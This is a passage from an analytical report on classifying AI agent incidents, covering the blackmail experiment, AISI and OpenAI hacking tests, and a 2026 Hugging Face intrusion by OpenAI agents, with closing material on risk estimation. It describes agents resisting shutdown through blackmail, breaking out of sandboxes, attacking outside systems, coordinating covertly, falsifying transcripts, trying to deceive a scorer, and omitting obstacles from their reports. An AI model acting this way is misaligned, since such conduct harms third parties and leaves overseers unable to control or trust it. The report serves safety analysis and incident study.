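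But an ordinary task can lead to some of the most worrying behaviour. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has to acquire beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. These are all means to getting the coffee, so the robot intends them by the paper's definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same point about power and resources, which are useful for a wide range of goals. They consider the objection that moderate power is usually enough, but reply that this may not hold for open-ended goals. "Maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight", sets no limit on what an agent could usefully do. The rent task was limited, because the agent had nothing more to gain once the table was full.

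Both kinds of agent therefore belong in the category. Each chooses its unauthorised steps and can adapt to a barrier, and the threat of prison deters neither. The two kinds need different remedies, so an incident report should state which was involved. The developer could test this by adapting Ward and colleagues' method and rerunning the rent task with the council's figures on a public page. If the agent copies them and leaves the password alone, the break-in was probably a means of getting the figures. If it still looks for a way into the staff account, it may have some other goal, although a habit from training could produce the same result.

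Some cases will remain unclear. The system that aimed to get its software changes accepted began with something close to its assigned task, and training turned acceptance, a sign of good work, into the goal. But a category can be useful even if its edges are blurred, as with towns and villages. In a doubtful case, the developer would be wise to assume that the agent has a goal of its own. If the agent broke into a system only to complete its assigned task, the developer could change how it handles blocked tasks and test it on similar ones, whereas an agent with its own goal might cause trouble in any job that gave it an opportunity.

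## Do AI agents knowingly go beyond their instructions?

The rent agent read the council's login page before it looked for a password, but it may not have recognised the page as a limit and may have treated it as another form to fill in. If agents overstep only because they misread what they are allowed to do, their actions can reasonably be called mistakes, and clearer instructions should prevent most of them. Clearer instructions won't be enough if agents overstep while representing the limit, meaning that the system contains information about the limit and this information affects what it does. In that case, there would be a stronger argument for treating rogue AI as a separate category.

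Researchers can't directly observe whether an agent knows it is exceeding its instructions, so they look for signs, such as written reasoning that mentions the limit or attempts to hide what it did. Both signs can mislead. Language models mimic human writing, so a mention of rules may mean little, and the rent agent may have left the password out of its report only because the report was about rents. Researchers can also state the limit more clearly and run the task again. If the agent now stops at the login page, it had probably assumed that logging in was allowed because nothing said otherwise. If it still logs in, a vague instruction doesn't explain its behavior.

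### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the best-known early experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several developers handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

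Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. The researchers also tried adding explicit rules, including one against using personal information as leverage, and in one comparison this cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The remaining 37% is better evidence that models knowingly go beyond their instructions than the written reasoning is, because those models had the relevant information even if their written reasoning doesn't accurately describe their thinking.

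The obvious criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The affair and the shutdown were the most striking facts in the inbox, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. They acknowledged this, and also that putting so much important information together might have nudged the models into using it. They knew of no such behaviour in real use, but built the scenario to find failures of this kind before they caused real harm.

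*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) more broadly criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unintended goals, by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, saw human traits that weren't there and lacked a strong theory to test. This criticism applies most to quoted snippets of a model's reasoning. It applies less to comparisons of runs with and without a rule, which are ordinary controlled experiments. Even so, the blackmail test shows only that some 2025 models could override a stated rule, not how often they would have done so in real use.

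### How later models respond to a barrier

Several tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are closer to ordinary work. They compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products.

One test begins just after a second AI model has refused an agent's request to run a command and told it not to try anything similar. The agent can stop, look for a safer route or try to get round the refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying much the same thing again, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent runs into a barrier in its environment, such as an access error or a content warning. Sol looked for another way to finish the job in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

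The two tests used different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that these models, like many people, treat an explicit "no" differently from an access error, which might only mean that a file has moved. The rent agent also faced a less explicit barrier, since a login page doesn't expressly forbid looking for somebody else's password.

OpenAI also tested whether models would respect a limit that nobody had stated. Its researchers picked hacking exercises that were nearly or completely impossible, to see whether the models would cheat when honest attempts failed, and planted a second copy of the answer in equipment outside the assigned target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Because the exercises were so hard, the researchers would expect a rate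 far below 55.4% in normal use.

For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final step, while another model imitated the tools. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, which is about one in 1,600 for Astra. In one of these, a user had asked Astra for some test accounts. When its request through the normal route was denied, Astra created them through an administrative connection that the user hadn't approved. Although Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, it received more for searching for credentials, which is what the rent agent did.

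OpenAI attributes most such behaviour in coding work to overeagerness, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. An agent that works on this assumption isn't defying its instructions, but it may have all the facts it needs and still go wrong in how it handles doubt about what is allowed. By Shah and colleagues' definition, that would be misalignment rather than a mistake.

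### Real people in the July tests

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) while trying to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

About a fifth of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one in 35 for Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Agents therefore probably went out of bounds on their own fewer than 10 times.

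AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It had also left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The public can't use the models in this form.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to win over the volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, this was AISI's clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

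The editing is good evidence that the agent had information about what the maintainer would object to. It is weaker evidence that the agent recognised AISI's limits, because deceiving the target is a normal part of hacking. A security tester hired by a bank to get past its guards also lies to them. An attempt to hide the work from AISI itself would have been stronger evidence that the agent recognised those limits.

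The limits were also unclear. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the challenge required going out of scope. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

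He is right that the set-up made the attacks possible, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled them. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. Open internet access allowed an agent to reach the maintainer, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to deceive them.

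### The September simulation

AISI then built a test based on incidents of this kind and used it on GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the test, the agent works on a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Everything is simulated, and other language models generate the responses of websites and people. AISI again switched off the classifiers.

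The older GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Greater skill may explain part of the difference, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general. Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to respect barriers but had less effect on what it does when it finds an unexpected opening with no barrier.

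The simulation gives better evidence of knowledge than the July runs. AISI closely examined a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of scope, and in every one Astra considered in its reasoning what the scope was. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

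An agent that asks whether it may attack something recognises that the answer could be no, so simple ignorance can't explain the runs in which agents asked. The agent could still have made an honest mistake, because an employee whose manager said "use your best judgement" might reasonably take it as a yes. This explanation is much less convincing where Astra had identified the reply as automated, because it treated the reply as approval despite recognising that probably nobody had read the request.

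### Stating the limit

In four of the tests, runs in which the limit was unclear can be compared with runs in which researchers spelled out the limit or the harm. Two of these are the blackmail test and AISI's simulation. In the third, OpenAI ran simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, both with and without a policy listing when the agent must ask for approval. In the fourth, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data for a study of AI welfare, and some prompts explained the harm that false labels would do.

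| Behaviour | Model | Limit or harm not spelled out | Limit or harm spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail at a fictional company | One of the 2025 models | 96% | 37% |
| Simulated attacks on outside targets | GPT-6 Astra | 12% (60 of 499 runs) | 0.4% (2 of 500 runs) |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
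| False labels in research data | GPT-6 Astra | 0.17% (17 of 10,000 runs) | None in 20,000 runs |

The 12% figure for simulated attacks comes from OpenAI's system card, published over three weeks before AISI's figure of 29.2%. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test, so the size of the fall is more informative than the starting point.

That fall supports the sceptics. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet, nearly all the attacks stopped, as we would expect if Astra had mostly been exploiting an ambiguity. A company could prevent most such attacks with one clear sentence, if somebody thought of it beforehand. But two runs still ended in attacks, and a vague instruction or a slip can't easily explain a many-step attack on a forbidden target. If that rate held, a company that ran a similar task 10,000 times would see about 40 attacks, although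 two events are too few for a reliable estimate.

The office tasks show that behaviour that continues despite a clear rule can still be a mistake. The policy barely changed Astra's overall rate, but these tasks included similar-looking resources that an agent could easily confuse, and knowing when to ask for approval doesn't help an agent that has picked the wrong file.

Apollo's result suggests knowledge more strongly. After somebody explained the consequences, none of the 20,000 runs contained false labels, whereas about 34 would have at the original rate. Random slips would be unlikely to disappear so completely, although the explanation may also have made the model more careful. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or held back a correction. This is better evidence of knowledge than deceiving an outsider, because Astra was concealing something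 from the person in charge. It was also very rare, and far less common than in Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its simulation, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

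The press accounts are weaker evidence than the experiments because they give no rates or test designs. Inaccurate reports may also be mistakes rather than lies, since an agent that has taken hundreds of steps may summarise them badly. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by checking whether the errors favour the agent. A deceptive agent's errors should mostly make its work look better or more obedient than it was, whereas a poor summariser should sometimes confess to things it didn't do.

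The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra helps explain why agents overstep. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it also carried on without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. If the same training produces both persistence and overstepping, a developer can't remove the overstepping without making the model somewhat less persistent.

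Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, meaning obstacles it had noticed.

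### Did the agents think it was real?

The agents may have been playing a part. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might blackmail a fictional executive because that seems to fit the story, and might attack a simulated target because it has inferred that nobody can get hurt. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it suspected a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets.

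Awareness of a test can also make a model behave better. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Unless the model was also role-playing when it made these statements, role-play can't explain most of the blackmail. The difference also means that good test results may be misleading. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

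Models can also be wrong about what is real. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models broke into real organisations during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI can't yet say when the agents in its own July runs understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent attacks a real company while believing it is fictional, it has made a factual error, so "mistake" describes at least part of what went wrong. The company suffers the same damage, though, so a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour in simulations just because the model called them simulations.

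An agent's written reasoning may become less useful for telling whether it knowingly went beyond its instructions. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. Reasoning that never mentions a limit is therefore poor evidence that the agent was unaware of it. Researchers will have to rely more on comparing how agents behave with and without a rule, in settings realistic enough for the agents to take seriously.

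## How should the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 be classified?

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder to classify than the rent agent's break-in because hundreds of agents took part, OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safeguards, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. It is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

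### From the first warnings to the shutdown

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure hacking ability. Each exercise gives the agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions ruled out getting the flag in any other way. Some exercises are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

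OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it tested them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, or the standing instructions and automatic reviews that steer the models in ordinary use. It relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each of them to work alone. But they could install software from an internal package store, which could reach the internet.

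About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The isolation began to fail in May, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, and tried to reach the internet through the package store. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file, and agents that found such notes began adding their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the store as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

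On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff then discovered the unauthorised administrator access, took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about. They also rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

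OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Other staff had seen the messages in May and June, so part of the failure was that this information didn't reach those leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt store. That evening an agent with an impossible exercise asked for help by creating a folder whose name was a message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

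On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to get inside on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

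Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. By then its agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

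OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. Stopping the research model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and OpenAI halted all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. OpenAI then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

The two reports mostly agree on this sequence, although OpenAI counts 14 working credentials in the 10 July discovery, and Wijk and colleagues count two. They differ more seriously on whether the agents falsified the records of their work. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output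 was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had secretly replaced the command. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant different logs.

### What were the agents trying to get?

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". On this reading, they were like students who steal exam answers.

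Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents had a different main motive. Agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise from information that ExploitGym's creators had published. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, reports that this took them less than four hours. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended weakness. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. They hoped to find its code at Hugging Face, or records of earlier tests that showed how it worked.

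Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

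The agents' behavior after they had the flags is stronger evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in August that most of the agents already had the correct flag, many of them for days, but kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. If they had only wanted the flag, they would have had no reason to continue. This comes close to a naturally occurring version of Ward and colleagues' test for intention, and it supports the finding that the agents mainly wanted to get past the scorer. They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed on the first night by submitting it.

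The two readings differ on whether the agents used forbidden means or pursued an unauthorised end. If they wanted solutions, they were close to the rent agent, which broke into a website to get figures that somebody had asked for. If they wanted to deceive the scorer, their goal had changed from retrieving the flag by hacking the assigned program to getting a pass, whether or not they had done the work. The rent agent would have made a similar change if it had invented the council's rents and then tried to make the table look genuine.

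Passing was not an alien goal, because the agents were taking a test and their training had rewarded them for succeeding at tasks. But OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities, and a pass obtained by deception would have made the measurement false. The agents therefore fall between the two kinds of rogue AI, those that use forbidden means and those that have their own goals. They most resemble the software-writing system that learned to aim for its reviewers' approval.

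Some behaviour doesn't fit either reading. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help other agents. Peers urged one agent to give up a large remaining budget, and it reasoned that the value of its own run was "maybe already near zero". Many of these agents believed they had spoiled their chances by looking at the calculated flag, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI's explanation is that training the model to collaborate through an approved tool also taught it to collaborate in other ways, and that agents adopted goals from one another. An agent could then work towards a goal that no person had given it and that didn't help with its own task.

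The agents showed little sign of any lasting interest in Hugging Face. The most prolific coordinator on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the agents in such incidents don't have persistent goals of their own.

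### Accident, misuse, structural risk or rogue AI?

The intrusion was an accident in the sense that nobody intended the harm. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Nobody had planned for agents to spend days on impossible exercises either. Willison calls it an "accidental attack", and OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

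The intrusion is hard to call "unexpected". Before the restart on 7 July, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate through the package store and take control of it. A reasonable developer would have expected agents in the same test to try to get out again, so this kind of intrusion was foreseeable, as California claims in its suit of November 2026. OpenAI's later investigation also found that agents had used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, so a thorough inquiry at the time might have identified Hugging Face as the likely victim.

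OpenAI was also to blame, because it could have taken simple precautions, such as stopping the test on 27 June or keeping it paused until the agents had no route to the internet. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. "Accident" is therefore accurate only if it doesn't imply that the event was unforeseeable or that nobody was at fault.

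The case for calling it misuse rests on the safeguards that OpenAI removed. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving its agents the standing instructions and software from its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test by more than 99%. Removing these safeguards made the intrusion more likely.

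But OpenAI removed them to measure the models' abilities, and the instructions limited the agents to their assigned targets. No user was involved, and there is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face's data. The decision may have been reckless or negligent, but it wasn't misuse in the narrower sense.

Structural risk is harder to assess because the reports contain little about why people made their decisions. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store, which suggests pressure to keep going. After the intrusion, it tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", so it evidently saw a trade-off between safety and speed. But OpenAI could also have resumed quickly because it wrongly trusted its repairs. Neither report shows that a rival's progress or a release date influenced the decision to resume.

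The intrusion probably doesn't meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion for a structural risk, because OpenAI could have prevented the July attack with a single decision to stop the test in June and not resume it. Structural pressure may better explain why such incidents keep happening. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Even if OpenAI had paused, a similar intrusion might have happened at another company.

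"Rogue AI" describes the agents' conduct well. They chose to pursue the intrusion over a long series of steps, though neither OpenAI's instructions nor its permissions allowed it. They divided the work, appointed coordinators and made rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Many recognised that they had gone beyond their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its exercise was impossible and its peers were taking part.

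A few agents held back, which makes it harder to argue that the rest couldn't recognise a limit. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

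The evidence of concealment is more mixed. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. Many reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but they seldom reasoned about hiding from people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking title. An agent that deceives a scorer may be willing to deceive a supervisor too, but the transcripts don't show a general plan to hide the agents' actions from OpenAI's staff.

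The main objection to calling the intrusion "rogue" is that OpenAI's own choices explain much of the behaviour. In training, OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post with an exact time, through a page that had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Its attempts to train agents to work together seem to have had a similar side effect.

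This is good evidence that OpenAI helped to cause the behaviour, though it doesn't show that anybody authorised the attack. Nguyen and colleagues are right to keep attention on the company. The evidence also shows that better isolation wouldn't be enough, because a model that has learned to look for a way round every obstacle will do the same in the next test environment.

### Two other break-ins

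In two other incidents in 2026, agents entered systems without authorisation. In the first, which Anthropic disclosed in July, a configuration error let its Claude models out of a supposed simulation and into the systems of three organisations. A model that believed its instructions would have thought that its targets were imaginary and that it had permission to attack them.

The main failure was therefore in the set-up. Anthropic's models would have been rogue only if they had realised that a target was real and carried on. They might have realised this from what they saw, since a real organisation's systems may contain clues that no simulation would include. Many of the agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that they had left the test.

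In the second case, in June, the OpenAI research agent broke into the Australian Medicare statistics website. Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, even in a simulation. It seems to have been trying to get the information its task required, unlike the agents that were trying to deceive a scorer. This makes it the clearest of the three cases of an agent using forbidden means to do its assigned task.

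| Incident | What people asked for | Why the agents broke in | What would address the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking exercises against assigned programs | To find a way past a scorer, after many had met impossible exercises | Training that doesn't reward cheating, and permission to give up |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Tests that their instructions described as a simulation | A configuration error gave them real targets | Checking that a test is isolated before it starts |
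| Medicare statistics | Research on public spending on healthcare | To get round a block on the information they needed | Training agents to stop and report when something blocks them |

Better barriers and monitoring might have prevented all three break-ins, and a victim would need to make much the same repairs after each. But accurate information would have affected them differently. If Anthropic's models had been told that their targets were real, they might have left them alone. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been told how the scorer worked, they would probably have submitted their calculated flags and never attacked anyone. They would still have cheated, and OpenAI would have overestimated their abilities without knowing why.

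### The description that fits best

The Hugging Face intrusion is best described as a foreseeable accident that OpenAI could have prevented, in which rogue agents did the harm. Both labels can apply because "accident" refers to what people intended and "rogue" to what the agents did. Misuse doesn't fit, and the case for structural risk is plausible but unproven. On Uuk and colleagues' scale, the intrusion was probably a bounded loss of control, because the harm was serious but people could still stop the agents once they noticed them.

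If investigators could use only one label, "rogue AI" would be more informative than "accident". Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations were accidents too, and checking the network connection might have prevented them. That check would not change the habits the research model learned in training. Whichever label they use, investigators should also record OpenAI's decisions, because readers can't tell from "rogue" alone who restarted the tests.

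New evidence could change this verdict. A message showing that somebody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter outside systems would make the intrusion misuse. Records showing that staff asked for a longer pause and managers refused because of a competitor would strengthen the structural explanation. Evidence that agents hid their work from people would strengthen the case for calling it rogue AI, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule this out, because successful falsification might leave no trace. Their inquiry also didn't cover the days after 13 July, when agents gained far more control over OpenAI's own systems.

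The most useful evidence would come from rerunning the research model in a secure copy of the test, with only solvable exercises and an exact description of how the scorer works. If the model stayed within its limits, the impossible exercises and its mistaken belief about the scorer would explain most of what happened. If it still tried to get out, that would suggest a more general tendency, or a goal of its own. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the intrusion.

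## How does the classification change risk assessment?

The Hugging Face intrusion is easier to classify now than it would have been to predict. When a company estimates the risk of its next test, the information it collects depends on the kind of event it expects. For accidents, it needs to know how often things fail, and for misuse, how many people want to do harm. For a rogue agent, it needs to know what the agent can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. These methods can produce very different risk estimates for the same safeguards.

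### Three ways to estimate a risk

The expected number of accidents is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, the number of times something could fail. Suppose an agent overwrites the wrong file once in 100,000 tasks (the numbers in this and the next few examples are invented). A company that gives it a million tasks a year should expect about ten overwritten files. This method works well if next year's tasks resemble last year's, because an accident doesn't become more likely when it would help the agent.

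The risk of misuse depends on how many people want to cause the harm, how much AI adds to their ability, and how often safeguards fail to stop them. Suppose 200 people want to attack hospital computers and 1% of them would succeed without AI, so two attacks would succeed. AI would raise each person's chance to 6%, but the developer's safeguards block nine in ten, so only 20 people get the help. Their extra five percentage points add one attack. The estimate needs a baseline to separate the attacks AI adds from those that would succeed anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses one for biological and chemical weapons, measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

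For rogue AI, the three factors are opportunity, propensity and capability. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 rent tasks, and its agent reaches a login page in 500 of them (opportunity). If the agent looks for a way in on 2% of those occasions (propensity) and succeeds half the time (capability), the firm should expect five break-ins.

A firm that treated the break-ins as accidents could have measured a rate of one in 2,000 tasks and reached the same total. The methods give different forecasts when conditions change. If half of next year's councils use login pages, the firm should expect 50 break-ins, but the old accident rate would still give five. A new model with better hacking skills would also make the old rate misleading, even if it was no more inclined to break in.

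*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides opportunity into three parts. An agent's deployment context is its job and the setting for that job, so scanning old documents for an army is a different context from choosing targets for the same army. Its affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as an email account. Its permissions are what it may do with those means. For instance, an agent might be able to open a social media site but be allowed only to read it.

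Stix and colleagues advise governments and companies to focus on these outside factors for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous, but anyone can ask whether a task requires internet access. Stix and colleagues accept that such limits make agents less useful, and that future systems might get around the limits or persuade people to lift them.

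As that last possibility shows, the three factors affect one another, which is a weakness of multiplying them. The rent agent had no password until it found one in an old document, so its skill at searching created an opportunity that the firm hadn't given it. An assessor who measures opportunity with a weak model and capability with a strong one will underestimate the risk.

### Three safeguards and ten tries

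The difference between a mistake and a deliberate attempt shows up most clearly when several safeguards protect the same thing. Imagine that an agent can reach a company's payroll records only by getting past a command filter, a network barrier and a check on its access rights. Each safeguard fails once in 100 times, and a failure in one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A mistaken command gets one try at each, so its chance of getting past all three is:

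0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

A rogue agent can keep trying. If it gets ten independent tries at a safeguard, its chance of getting past is 1 minus the chance that the safeguard holds all ten times:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.0956, or about 9.6%

Its chance of getting past all three in turn is then:

0.0956 × 0.0956 × 0.0956 ≈ 0.00087, or about 0.087%

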